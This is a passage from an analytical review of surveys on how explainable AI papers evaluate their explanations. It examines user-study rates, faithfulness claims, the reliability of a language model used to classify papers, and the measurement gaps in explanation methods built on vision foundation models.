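The denominator is also doubtful. A search for "transparen" near "AI" will pick up articles about transparency rules for AI companies. Scopus covers many sciences, so the set probably also includes many papers that apply an existing explanation method to a problem in medicine or engineering. Suh and colleagues tried to correct for this by assuming that about 6% of the whole set was off-topic, the same fraction as in the 253 papers they scored. This correction barely changes the result. But a paper that mentions user evaluation is more likely than most to present something to evaluate, so the off-topic fraction of the whole set is probably higher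 than 6%.

Suh and colleagues argue that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of the papers would have tested their explanations on people. This reasonably supports their broader point, since most of the papers would still lack a user study after any plausible correction, but it does not support the "fewer than 1%" in their title. The 0.7% is best treated as a minimum, and the true share of their set is more likely to be a few percent.

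According to the laboratory's news item, fewer than a dozen of approximately 1,000 papers that never mention humans provide any validation. This appears to describe a check on the unread papers. If these were a random sample of the 18,001 papers, and 11 of them contained a user study, there would be about 200 more such papers in the whole set. The overall share would then be 1.8%, or at most about 2.6% after allowing for sampling error.

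Neither the news item nor the paper explains how anyone chose 1,000 papers. The number probably comes from the paper's statement that for every 1,000 papers that do not explicitly mention humans, fewer than 8 provide validation. This restates the 0.7%, because 128 out of 18,254 is 7 per 1,000. The statement is also wrong, since Suh and colleagues found all 128 papers by searching for mentions of humans. There is therefore no real sample from which to calculate an upper limit.

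### Papers that mention testing with people

The survey's second result is more reliable because it concerns only papers that the team read. Of the 237 on-topic papers that contained terms for testing with people, 128 (54%) tested their explanations on people and 109 (46%) did not. One passage in the survey gives the first share as 56%, which does not match these counts.

Some of the 109 papers without a study justified the omission by describing their method as explainable by design. Others treated training their model on data from people as enough. Suh and colleagues report that almost all papers without human testing showed how well the algorithm performed, sometimes with a few example outputs.

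Suh and colleagues describe all 237 papers as making claims about humans, but a paper could match their search terms without claiming to have tested anything on people. For example, an abstract might say that a new metric avoids the expense of human evaluation. That paper would match the query and be counted among the 109 (46%) that failed the test. Nobody has reported how many of the 109 papers are like this, so the 46% can't be read as the share of papers that promised a user study and didn't run one.

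### Two smaller counts

Suh and colleagues took their scoring rule from Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, who in 2017 examined 23 papers from a workshop on explainable AI. According to Suh and colleagues, four of these papers cited relevant social science, one built a model on it, and none included empirical testing. Miller and colleagues called their survey a "light scan of the literature". Even if the 23 papers were a random sample of that year's research, as much as 12% of that research could still have included empirical testing.

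The other count, by Wells and Bednarz in 2021, covered 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. Suh and colleagues report that 17 of the papers had no user testing, so the other eight, or 32%, had some. That is higher than the 22% from Nauta and colleagues, but with so few papers the difference means little.

Miller and colleagues' criticism does not seem to have changed its readers' habits. Eleven of the 253 papers cited it, and only six of those included a human evaluation.

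### What user studies measure

The 73 papers in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* contain 77 user studies, in which researchers measured 30 different properties. These were the most common:

| Property | Studies (of 77) |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI system | 46 |
| Understanding of the AI system | 31 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 22 |
| Performance on the task | 20 |

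The search terms included "trust" and "understandable", so the first two numbers are probably too high for user studies in general. Only about a quarter of the studies measured whether people did their task better. Trust is a questionable goal by itself, because an explanation that makes people trust a bad model does harm.

Satisfaction is also weak evidence. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an assistant that teaches chess concepts to argue that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. A study that compares a new explanation with none will therefore tend to favour the new one. Researchers could guard against this with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no useful information. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the user studies they analysed lacked such safeguards.

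Asking people to predict the model's output is a more demanding test, but it also has problems. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) had participants predict a simulated AI's decisions using artificial explanations whose exact correctness was known. Fewer participants predicted accurately when the explanations were less correct, though not every drop in correctness made a difference. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. Some predicted the decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Participants' own ratings tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so ratings would be least informative for flawed explanations, which most need checking.

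Many user studies are also small. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found an average of 34.5 participants per study. Among the purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, and only six of these listed the sample size as a limitation. Small samples are sometimes reasonable, for instance in interviews or when the participants are specialists, but they become a problem when researchers generalise from them. Peters and Carman found that 88% of the 220 papers they reviewed gave no justification for the sample size, while 68% drew conclusions about people or users in general. They found no evidence that quantitative studies with broader conclusions had tested more people.

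Suh and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they accepted. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three domain experts. Some researchers asked participants to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors. A stricter rule would have accepted fewer papers, but it would not have found the user studies that the search missed.

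### Whether every new method needs a user study

Researchers disagree about whether explanations must be tested on people. Suh and colleagues think that anyone who calls a method explainable should do so. They compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender can't know that it worked until someone confirms receiving and understanding it. They argue that even short or plainly worded explanations need testing, because brief texts in a reader's own language can still be confusing. They add that consulting experts during development is no substitute for testing, because experts can vastly overestimate how well they understand methods they helped to create.

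The most common objection to user studies is that they are slow and expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who found user studies in 11% of more recent papers, suspect that machine learning researchers avoid them for this reason. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a study in which researchers gave professional fraud analysts explanations from three popular methods, LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter. None of the methods improved the analysts' decisions compared with the baseline, which no computed score would have established. But the researchers also wrote that the study was hard to organise, because the analysts had to take time away from their normal work. In their next project, on matching papers to peer reviewers, they began with substitute tasks and substitute users.

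Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, object on different grounds. They consider user studies invaluable for judging how a system presents explanations, but want mainly computational tests for the algorithm that generates them. For a bird classifier, computational tests can check whether a heatmap marks the pixels that affected the output, and birdwatchers can judge whether its colours are easy to read. Sokol and Vogt also point out that researchers can compute another metric after an experiment ends, but repeating a user study under new conditions is expensive.

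This division of labour is sensible, but Sokol and Vogt take it too far with counterfactual explanations. They suggest that new algorithms for producing these need only computational tests, because researchers have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly with people. People may well understand "the bank would have approved the loan if your income were £2,000 higher", but they may not understand the output of a new algorithm that changes nine features at once.

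Compulsory user studies could also reward simple explanations over accurate ones. If participants prefer an explanation that mentions one familiar feature, an author has a reason to leave out the four others that the model used. In response to the general complaint that people are biased, Suh and colleagues note that standard machine learning benchmarks also contain human biases and researchers use them anyway. This is a good reply to worries about unrepresentative participants, but it does not help when the study measures the wrong thing, since a larger and more diverse group could still prefer the misleading explanation. Measuring how well people predict the model's behaviour is a partial remedy.

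Early-stage methods are another difficult case. Suh and colleagues note that no pharmaceutical company would distribute a new drug without clinical trials, however promising the simulations and mouse trials were. The comparison is persuasive for a system that doctors are about to use. But drug researchers publish those earlier results, and a paper on a new explanation algorithm may be at a similar stage. The risk is that nobody ever goes on to test the algorithm on people. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the author's joint work with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun, complains that researchers design explanation methods without thinking much about how anyone will use them.

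The most reasonable rule is that the evidence should match the claim. Researchers who say that their heatmaps help doctors understand a model should test them on doctors. If they claim only that the heatmaps mark the pixels the model relied on, they should test faithfulness instead. Suh and colleagues accept a similar exception for papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, because experts can check the discoveries directly. They believe such papers are a small minority but did not count them. They also did not count how many of the 18,254 papers claim that people will understand their explanations, which is the denominator this rule requires.

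## A language model's reading of 617 papers from 2023 to 2025

Suh and colleagues would have had to read 18,254 papers to find out what each one claims. Language models can do that kind of reading with little human effort, and Moshkovitz and colleagues used one to record the claims of 617 explainable AI papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The model classified 56% of the papers as claiming to test faithfulness. It classified 11% as claiming to include a user study, compared with the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues found by keyword search. The accuracy of both of the model's figures depends on how often it misread a paper, which Moshkovitz and colleagues checked only lightly.

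### How papers entered the survey

The survey covers NeurIPS and ICML for 2023 and 2024, and ICLR for 2024 and 2025. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched abstracts for "explainability", "explainable", "interpretability" and "interpretable". A language model then judged whether each paper primarily claims to study the explainability of machine learning models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the goals, methods and evaluation of each paper that passed.

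Whether a paper counts therefore depends on how its authors describe it. Srinivas (2026) concedes that there was no other criterion in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about the project he co-wrote. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that no better criterion is possible while the field lacks a formal definition of explainability.

None of the four keywords matches "explanation", "saliency" or "attribution", so a paper whose abstract offers "a new saliency method that gives better explanations" would not have reached the model. Nauta and colleagues' search would have matched the word "explanations", but only in a title.

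Moshkovitz and colleagues report no separate check of the relevance filter, but other researchers have tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same role. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the model filtered papers on AI safety and ethics after a keyword search. Two people reviewed 120 of its decisions. One agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113, and the two reviewers agreed with each other on 111. If the model does as well on explainability papers, the filter is a minor source of error.

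The mix of papers that passed the filter matters more. About half claim to study models that are interpretable by construction, and some of those models may be simple enough to need no faithfulness test. About a quarter claim to study post-hoc explanations. The share of post-hoc papers that test faithfulness would be more informative, but Moshkovitz and colleagues don't report it.

### What the papers claim

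The main percentages are averages of six shares, one for each conference and year. To check whether the results were specific to machine learning conferences, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about papers from CVPR 2025 (computer vision) and ACL 2025 (language processing).

| The paper claims to | Six-conference average | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a new method as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
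| Compare with existing methods | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Test faithfulness by experiment | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| Propose a new evaluation metric | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| Include a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |
| Simulate a user study | 4% | 8% | 14% |

In a simulated user study, software takes the place of the participants. The survey has no question about whether a paper measures explanation quality in any way, so it has no figure comparable to the 58% for 2014–2020.

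Since 77% of the papers claim a new method and 74% claim a comparison, at least 51% claim both. These comparisons may not cover explanation quality, because a paper can compare its method with earlier ones on classifier accuracy or speed alone. The question was also badly worded, since it asked whether the paper compares itself with existing methods or introduces an approach completely distinct from them, and many papers do both.

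User studies appear almost twice as often at CVPR and ACL as at the other conferences, although Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the main trends are similar across all of them. The trends for faithfulness are similar. The CVPR and ACL results also seem to rest on fewer papers than the 79 and 108 that Moshkovitz and colleagues say they analysed, because almost all the CVPR shares they print are multiples of 1/26 and almost all the ACL shares are multiples of 1/56. The 62% for CVPR is apparently 16 of 26 papers, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 78%. For ACL, 31 of 56 papers gives about 42% to 68%.

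The same arithmetic gives the number of papers in each of the six main shares. These counts add up to 614, close to the stated 617.

| Conference | Papers (inferred) | Claim a faithfulness experiment | Claim a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2023 | 114 | 49% | 11% |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 126 | 52% | 11% |
| ICML 2023 | 38 | 58% | 11% |
| ICML 2024 | 81 | 53% | 9% |
| ICLR 2024 | 92 | 63% | 11% |
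| ICLR 2025 | 163 | 61% | 11% |

No conference shows a clear rise in the share of papers with faithfulness experiments. The share rose by about two percentage points at NeurIPS and fell by five at ICML and two at ICLR. With so few papers, these changes could easily be due to chance.

The pooled share rises from 51% in 2023 to 56% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 because the mix of conferences changes. The 2023 papers include none from ICLR, and the 2025 papers come only from ICLR. In 2024, the share was about 11 points higher at ICLR than at NeurIPS.

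### Whether the model read the papers correctly

To check the model's answers, Moshkovitz and colleagues drew 25 random pairs of a paper and a question and answered them by hand. Their answers matched the model's on 22 of the 25 (88%). With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 70% to 96%.

The rate is also an average over 20 questions that vary widely in difficulty. For example, almost no paper claims to demonstrate an application in speech recognition, so a model that always answered "no" to that question would rarely be wrong. If the survey's averages are about right, someone who gave the more common answer to every question without reading any papers would be correct about 78% of the time. The model's 88% is higher, but a sample of 25 is too small to rule out that the model did no better than that.

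The 88% also doesn't apply to any particular question. With 25 pairs spread over 20 questions, each question came up little more than once on average, and there is a 28% chance that the faithfulness question never came up.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe how to correct a share counted by an unreliable reader. The correction needs the reader's sensitivity (how often it says "yes" when the true answer is yes) and specificity (how often it says "no" when the true answer is no):

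true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the model marked 88% of papers correctly for faithfulness, and all its mistakes were false positives, where it marked "yes" for an experiment that the paper doesn't claim. Out of 100 papers, it marked 56 "yes", and 12 of those were wrong. Sensitivity is then 100%. Specificity is 78.6%, because the model correctly marked "no" for 44 of the 56 papers that make no such claim. The formula gives (0.56 + 0.786 − 1) ÷ (1 + 0.786 − 1) = 0.44, so the true share would be 44%.

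The corrected share depends on the direction of the errors as well as their number. If sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, the two kinds of error would nearly cancel out and the corrected share would be 58%. If every error were a missed experiment, it would be 68%.

Studies of similar systems suggest that false positives are more common than false negatives. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, had language models answer four yes-or-no questions about papers on text generation, then compared the answers with human readings of 110 papers. Agreement ranged from 75% to 95% depending on the question, and nearly all the errors were false positives. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Yang and colleagues designed their system to avoid missing papers, and because most of the errors about automatic metrics and human evaluation came from papers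 that the human readers considered off topic. People also found some of the questions hard. When two readers judged whether each paper used automatic metrics, they agreed on only 80% of papers.

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, tested something closer to the faithfulness question. They gave three AI tools 102 articles containing the term "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern, and asked what role the term played in each. The tools recognised all 18 articles that discuss the pattern in substance, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that only mention it in passing as substantial. Two of the tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are much newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

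A paper can also mention faithfulness without testing it, for instance by calling its heatmaps faithful or summarising other people's tests. A model could wrongly count such a paper as reporting an experiment. The comparison is imperfect, because an article can treat a topic in more or less depth, while a paper usually either claims to have run an experiment or doesn't. The share of papers that claim a faithfulness experiment is probably somewhat below 56%, but estimating how far below would require reading more of them.

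The 11% for user studies looks more reliable. If the model had wrongly counted 12% of the papers without a user study as having one, the share would be about 12% even if no paper had one. The share was 11%, so the model must have made fewer such mistakes on this question than on the average one. User studies are also easy to recognise, since papers describe the participants and what they did. Among on-topic papers, Yang and colleagues found 96% agreement between people and models on whether a paper had a human evaluation.

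A better check would test each question separately. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a survey of how researchers run human evaluations of generated text, compared a language model's answers with human answers on 125 papers and reported the model's results only for questions on which its accuracy exceeded 75%. Even 125 papers may be too few to correct precisely for the model's errors. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and narrowing the confidence interval to 10 points takes about 200 hand-labelled cases for a single question.

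Even without reading errors, the survey would have recorded only whether papers claim to test faithfulness. Moshkovitz and colleagues chose to record claims because they doubt that language models can judge whether an experiment really tests faithfulness. Their question also doesn't define "faithfulness", so each paper's own definition applies. For saliency maps alone, they list tests that randomise the model's parameters, alter the input, or retrain the model without the supposedly important features. A method can pass one of these tests and fail another, and a paper that reports only the test its method passed would still count toward the 56%.

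### The mix of topics

Four of the 20 questions asked what kind of explanation a paper is mainly about. These are the six-conference averages:

| Topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders | 31% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19% |
| Feature attribution and saliency maps | 18% |
| Data attribution | 3% |

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature matches a recognisable concept. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a network, such as which components work together to produce an answer. Data attribution traces an output back to the training examples that influenced it.

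The topics overlap, and Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that many papers on sparse autoencoders are also presented as mechanistic interpretability. Since the shares total 71%, at least 29% of the papers fit none of the four topics. Some of these may be about written explanations, which had no separate question.

Mechanistic interpretability's share of papers grew at all three conferences, from 18% to 23% at NeurIPS, from 8% to 17% at ICML and from 20% to 30% at ICLR. The share for concept-based explanations stayed near a third at NeurIPS, fell at ICML and rose at ICLR. Feature attribution, the most common type in Nauta and colleagues' set, is now less common than both.

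Moshkovitz and colleagues do not break down the evaluation answers by topic, so the survey can't show whether faithfulness experiments are more common in papers on saliency maps than in papers on concept-based methods. The totals don't settle this either. About 192 papers are concept-based and about 343 claim a faithfulness experiment, but the overlap could be anywhere from none to all 192. The model answered every question for each paper, so anyone with its individual answers could easily calculate the shares.

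### What users of explanation methods do

Srinivas says the team wanted to test one possible defence of the field, which was that useful applications existed but were hidden inside companies and applied research groups. So the team sent out a questionnaire asking people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method.

Of the 43 people who replied, nine had used only inherently interpretable models. Moshkovitz and colleagues left those nine out of the main results, which cover the other 34. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

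| How they checked that explanations were correct | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 (44%) |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 (38%) |
| Used a quantitative metric | 12 (35%) |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct | 5 (15%) |
| Ran a user study | 4 (12%) |
| Did not check, and were unsure | 3 (9%) |

The most popular check, comparison with expert knowledge, measures plausibility. The five respondents who assumed their explanations were correct did so because the explanations matched what they expected, so they also relied on plausibility.

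Fifteen of the 34 (44%) also said they did not know how to check explanation quality, and the same number had trouble explaining the results to end users. As reasons for choosing a method, 18 cited ease of use or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and only 10 cited rigorous research behind it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues infer that practitioners ignore quantitative metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. The questionnaire didn't ask why people avoided metrics. People who don't know how to check an explanation may not know that the metrics exist or which ones to trust, and this simpler reason fits the answers at least as well.

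The survey is also a weak test of the defence that Srinivas describes. Of the 34 respondents, 24 worked at universities and only six in industry, so the survey would have missed most applications kept inside companies. Although 35% of respondents used a metric, the sample is so small that the share in a larger population could be anywhere from about 22% to 52%, even if the respondents were a random sample of it.

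The respondents' methods differ from those in the conference papers. Of the 34 respondents, 24 (71%) had used feature attribution, but only 18% of the papers are mainly about it. Four (12%) had used mechanistic interpretability. So if conferences neglect saliency maps and similar methods, that would affect tools that people use.

### Foundations or new methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues use both surveys to argue that the field has worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before agreeing on what an explanation is for or how to tell a good one from a bad one. While 77% of the papers propose a new method, only 11% claim to contain a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. The questionnaire answers also covered many methods, with 24 mentions of feature attribution spread over 16 techniques.

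They use the counterfactual explanation as their example of good practice. Its goal is to find the smallest change to the input that alters the output, which is precise enough for anyone to check whether a method achieves it. They contrast this with work on concepts. Researchers who claim to have extracted "human-understandable concepts" from a network usually haven't defined what would count as one, so readers can't tell what evidence would prove the claim wrong.

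They add that faithfulness is seldom enough. A mammogram heatmap may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found, but not help anyone decide what to do next. Their checklist for authors includes a clear definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that fits the stated goal, a concrete use, and an evaluation with people in the intended setting.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer several objections. Some researchers think that many current methods are so broken that building theory around them would waste effort, and that the field should drop them and try new ones. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that by foundations they mean goals and tests that future methods would have to meet, not necessarily theorems about existing methods.

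Others say that new methods bring useful results sooner, while foundational work may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that clear principles prevent wasted work in the long run. This is plausible, but neither survey tests it. In their questionnaire, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, which gives the objection some support. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more willing to reply, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

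The hardest objection is that deep learning produced working methods first, and its theory still lags behind them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning researchers could see their progress because predictions became more accurate on shared benchmarks. Explainability has no such signal, they argue, so more methods will add to the confusion.

This reply is convincing, but it supports only their call for shared evaluations, not their case for putting definitions first. Srinivas hopes that explainability will one day have an equivalent of ImageNet, the image classification challenge that computer vision researchers used to measure their progress. Those researchers agreed on a test without first agreeing on a formal definition of object recognition.

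The counts also support the argument less than they seem to. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticize methods that promise to help users, and exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. The survey includes mechanistic interpretability papers, some of which are not meant to help users, so their lack of a user study is not a failing. The preference for new methods is not recent either. Of the 361 papers that Nauta and colleagues kept, 312 (86%) had introduced one, though under a broader rule for what counted.

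## Explanations built on large pretrained vision models

Nauta and colleagues' count ends in 2020 and Moshkovitz and colleagues' begins in 2023. In between, many researchers began to build explanations with foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then reused for many tasks. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues surveyed explanation methods that use foundation models for images in *Explainability for Vision Foundation Models* (2025). They found quantitative results for only 36% of the methods, which they compare with the 58% from Nauta and colleagues.

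The share of papers that measure the quality of their explanations fell by 22 percentage points, possibly because the newer papers mostly offer concepts and text, which are harder to measure than heatmaps. The share could therefore have fallen even if researchers were as careful as before with each kind of explanation. Kazmierczak and colleagues also give few details of how they counted.

### What the foundation model does

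CLIP, released in 2021, is the most widely used foundation model in this work. It represents images and phrases as points in the same space, with matching pairs close together. A researcher can therefore score a photograph for "hooked beak" by measuring how close it lies to that phrase. Many recent concept bottleneck models get their concept scores this way, often after a language model has generated the list of concepts.

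SAM divides a photograph into meaningful regions, so a researcher can hide a whole wing instead of an arbitrary square of pixels. Stable Diffusion can edit a photograph until a classifier changes its answer, or generate test images that show the same object against different backgrounds. Models that accept both images and text, such as LLaVA and GPT-4, can write a justification or a chain of thought.

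Large pretrained vision models such as CLIP save labelling work, but they can make explanations harder to evaluate. Researchers used to need a dataset with labelled attributes, such as CUB, to train a concept bottleneck model, and they could check the predicted concepts against the same labels. With CLIP, they can use images without attribute labels, but then they have no labels to check the concepts against.

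CLIP itself is also opaque. Kazmierczak and colleagues ask whether its concept scores correspond to anything in the image or only to associations it learned in training. For example, if an albatross has tucked its head under its wing, CLIP might still give "hooked beak" a high score because its training captions mentioned albatrosses and hooked beaks together. Kazmierczak and colleagues list detecting explanations based on such scores as an open problem.

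### The 122 papers

Kazmierczak and colleagues surveyed 122 papers published up to January 2025. They included foundation models that take in or produce images or video, but left out models pretrained only on ImageNet because researchers disagree about whether these are foundation models. They don't report their search terms, venues or screening steps, so nobody can repeat the selection or judge which papers it missed.

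Of the 122 papers, 76 present inherently explainable models, 20 present post-hoc methods, and 26 deal with problems in explaining foundation models themselves. A diagram in the survey sorts the methods into the families below. It has 99 entries, compared with the 96 methods in the text, partly because one method for understanding video appears in two families.

| Family | Entries | How researchers usually evaluate it |
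|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 31 | Often selected examples; a few papers score answers to sub-questions |
| Concept bottleneck models | 30 | Often selected examples; a few papers use deletion or sparsity |
| Textual rationales | 12 | Similarity to reference explanations |
| Neuron or layer interpretation | 8 | User studies and image similarity for image generators; detection of known patterns for other models |
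| Datasets that probe a model for bias | 6 | Selected examples, left to the reader's judgement |
| Counterfactual images | 4 | Similarity to the original image |
| Input perturbation | 3 | Deletion or a variant of it |
| Prototype networks | 3 | Often selected examples; one paper uses deletion |
| Other inherently explainable models | 2 | Not described |

The deletion test hides the pixels that an explanation marks as important. Sparsity measures how few concepts an explanation uses. A textual rationale is a short justification that the system writes alongside its answer. A prototype network classifies an image by comparing it with typical examples learned in training.

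Written explanations and concept bottleneck models make up about three quarters of the entries. Only three entries use input perturbation, which produces feature attributions by changing parts of the image.

Research on foundation models still uses heatmaps. Nine of the 26 papers on problems adapt saliency methods to newer models. Researchers developed and tested many of these methods on older networks such as ResNet50, and some attention maps are inverted on CLIP. If the 36% covers only the 96 methods, it leaves out these nine papers, even though heatmaps are among the easiest explanations to measure.

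### What the 36% measures

The 36% comes from the preprint of the survey. The peer-reviewed version, *Explainability and vision foundation models*, appeared in *Information Fusion* in October 2025. In the preprint, Kazmierczak and colleagues describe their count as similar to the one by Nauta and colleagues, but they don't state the denominator or the rule for what counts as a quantitative result. 36% would be about 35 of the 96 methods or about 44 of all 122 papers.

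The gap is probably not due to chance. If the 312 older papers and the 96 newer methods were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 11 to 33 percentage points. Adding the nine saliency papers would not close the gap, because the share would rise only to 44 of 105, or 42%, even if all nine measured the quality of their explanations.

Different counting rules could explain the gap between the two surveys. Kazmierczak and colleagues presumably did not count classifier accuracy as a measure of explanation quality, since papers that propose a classifier nearly always report it and the share would otherwise be much higher. Nauta and colleagues did not count it either, except for explanations that make predictions themselves, such as rule lists. The final step of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts a class such as a species from the concepts, arguably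 belongs in that category, so their rule might count its accuracy.

If 10 of the 30 concept bottleneck papers are already among the 35 with quantitative results, counting the other 20 on accuracy alone would raise the total to 55 of 96, or 57%, and the gap would almost disappear. It isn't clear that Nauta and colleagues would have counted them, but the choice affects the result more than sampling error does.

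The table also suggests that the overall rate of 36% combines very different rates across families. Standard measures exist for textual rationales, counterfactual images and input perturbation, which together have 19 entries. If all 19 had quantitative results, only about 16 of the 35 papers with such results would come from other families. Even if all 16 were concept bottleneck or chain-of-thought papers, they would be only about a quarter of the 61 papers in those two families.

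Most of the measurements seem to concern plausibility. Kazmierczak and colleagues sort metrics by five qualities. One of these, "trustworthiness", corresponds to faithfulness. Another, "objectiveness", is how far people agree on an explanation, which is close to plausibility. They report that researchers measure objectiveness often and the other four qualities much less, so the share of methods with a faithfulness test is probably well below 36%.

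### Why these explanations are harder to measure

Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low share, one of which is that foundation models produce explanations in several formats, and a metric for one format may not suit another. Their list of metrics supports this, since all seven metrics meant only for text and all three meant only for concepts need reference data, such as explanations written by people. The deletion metric needs none, so a researcher with a heatmap can run it on any set of photographs.

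The other reason is that some authors call a method explainable because it resembles human reasoning. A chain of thought, for example, reads like a person working through a problem, but it is difficult to measure how well that resemblance explains the model. The resemblance is a poor reason to skip the measurement, because Kazmierczak and colleagues themselves warn that the parallel between neural networks and the human brain is largely unproven.

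Many of the chain-of-thought papers may also have aimed to get better answers from the model. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning can maintain or improve accuracy, and researchers have applied it to driving and mathematics. An author who adds reasoning steps for this purpose has less reason to test whether they explain the model. Nunes and Jannach found a similar pattern, with far fewer evaluations in papers that described tools than in papers that proposed explanation techniques.

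This affects the comparison with the 58%, because Nauta and colleagues searched for explanation-related words in titles. Their search would have missed a driving paper that uses a chain of thought but doesn't mention explanation or interpretability in its title. Kazmierczak and colleagues' corpus probably includes more papers in which explanation was a secondary aim.

### How the mix of methods can lower the share

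An invented example shows how the share of papers that include a measure of explanation quality can fall while authors' habits stay the same. Suppose there are two periods with 100 papers each. In both periods, authors measure explanation quality in 70% of papers on saliency maps, 40% of papers on concepts and 30% of papers on written explanations.

| Type of explanation | Share evaluated | Papers, earlier period | Evaluated | Papers, later period | Evaluated |
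|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 70% | 70 | 49 | 20 | 14 |
| Concepts | 40% | 20 | 8 | 40 | 16 |
| Text | 30% | 10 | 3 | 40 | 12 |
| All | | 100 | 60 | 100 | 42 |

The overall share of evaluated papers falls from 60% to 42%, although the evaluation rate within each group stays the same. If every group's rate rose by five percentage points, the overall share would still fall, to 47%.

The real shift in methods may be larger than the one in this example. Feature importance was the most common type of explanation in Nauta and colleagues' set. In Kazmierczak and colleagues' diagram, input perturbation has three entries, compared with 30 for concept bottleneck models and 43 for written explanations. Applying the invented rates to those 76 entries gives 27 evaluated papers, or 36%. This matches the reported figure only by coincidence, because the rates are invented and the calculation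 leaves out the smaller families. But the calculation shows that a change in the mix of methods could produce a share as low as 36% even if researchers evaluated each type of explanation as often as before.

A researcher would need each family's share of evaluated papers in both periods to find out how much of the real gap comes from the mix. Applying the newer shares to the older mix gives 60% again in the invented example, so the whole fall comes from the mix. If the result were 50%, 10 points of the fall would come from less frequent evaluation within families.

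Neither survey reports shares by family of methods. The shares for older papers might be calculated from Nauta and colleagues' published labels, but someone would have to reread the newer papers and apply the same rule. Kazmierczak and colleagues also selected papers that use foundation models, so they would have found a high proportion of concept and text methods even if most new explanation papers were still about heatmaps.

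The overall share is still useful for estimating how likely a paper on explaining image models with CLIP is to measure the quality of its explanations, whatever caused the share to fall. The cause matters when someone uses the fall to argue that researchers' standards have slipped, because a change in the mix of papers could also lower the share.

### Why the 58% and the 56% cannot be subtracted

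Another tempting comparison is between the 58% of papers with a quantitative evaluation in 2014–2020 and the 56% that claimed a faithfulness test in 2023–2025. Subtracting one from the other gives a fall of two points, which looks like no change at all. But the figures describe different things:

| | 2014–2020 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Any quantitative evaluation of explanation quality | A claim to test faithfulness by experiment |
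| Who decided | People reading each paper | A language model reading each paper |
| Denominator | Papers that introduce an explanation method | All papers mainly about explainability |
| Search | Words in titles | Words in abstracts |
| Venues | Twelve conferences across AI, web and data mining | Three machine learning conferences |

The first difference matters most, because the catalogue by Nauta and colleagues suggests that only about a fifth to a quarter of the older papers tested faithfulness, so 56% would be a rise of at least 30 points. If the true share were only 44% because of the language model's false positives, the rise would still be about 20 points.

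Some of that rise may come from how authors describe their work, and its size is uncertain because nobody has applied a single definition of faithfulness to both sets. Still, faithfulness testing probably became more common, and a two-point fall describes that change poorly.

Faithfulness experiments normally produce measurements, so at least 56% of the papers have a quantitative evaluation if the claims are accurate and the language model read them correctly. The true share could be higher, because some of the other 44% may measure something else, such as agreement with human labels.

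This minimum also makes it unlikely that the 36% applies to explainability research as a whole. Both recent surveys include papers from 2023 and 2024, but the share with faithfulness claims in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey is 20 points higher than the share with any quantitative result in Kazmierczak and colleagues' survey. Kazmierczak and colleagues cover only methods that use foundation models for images. Moshkovitz and colleagues cover a broader range, with vision applications in 46% of papers and language applications in 26%, and they don't separate out papers that use foundation models. Weak evaluation may therefore be concentrated in certain uses of foundation models, particularly concept bottlenecks and chains of thought.

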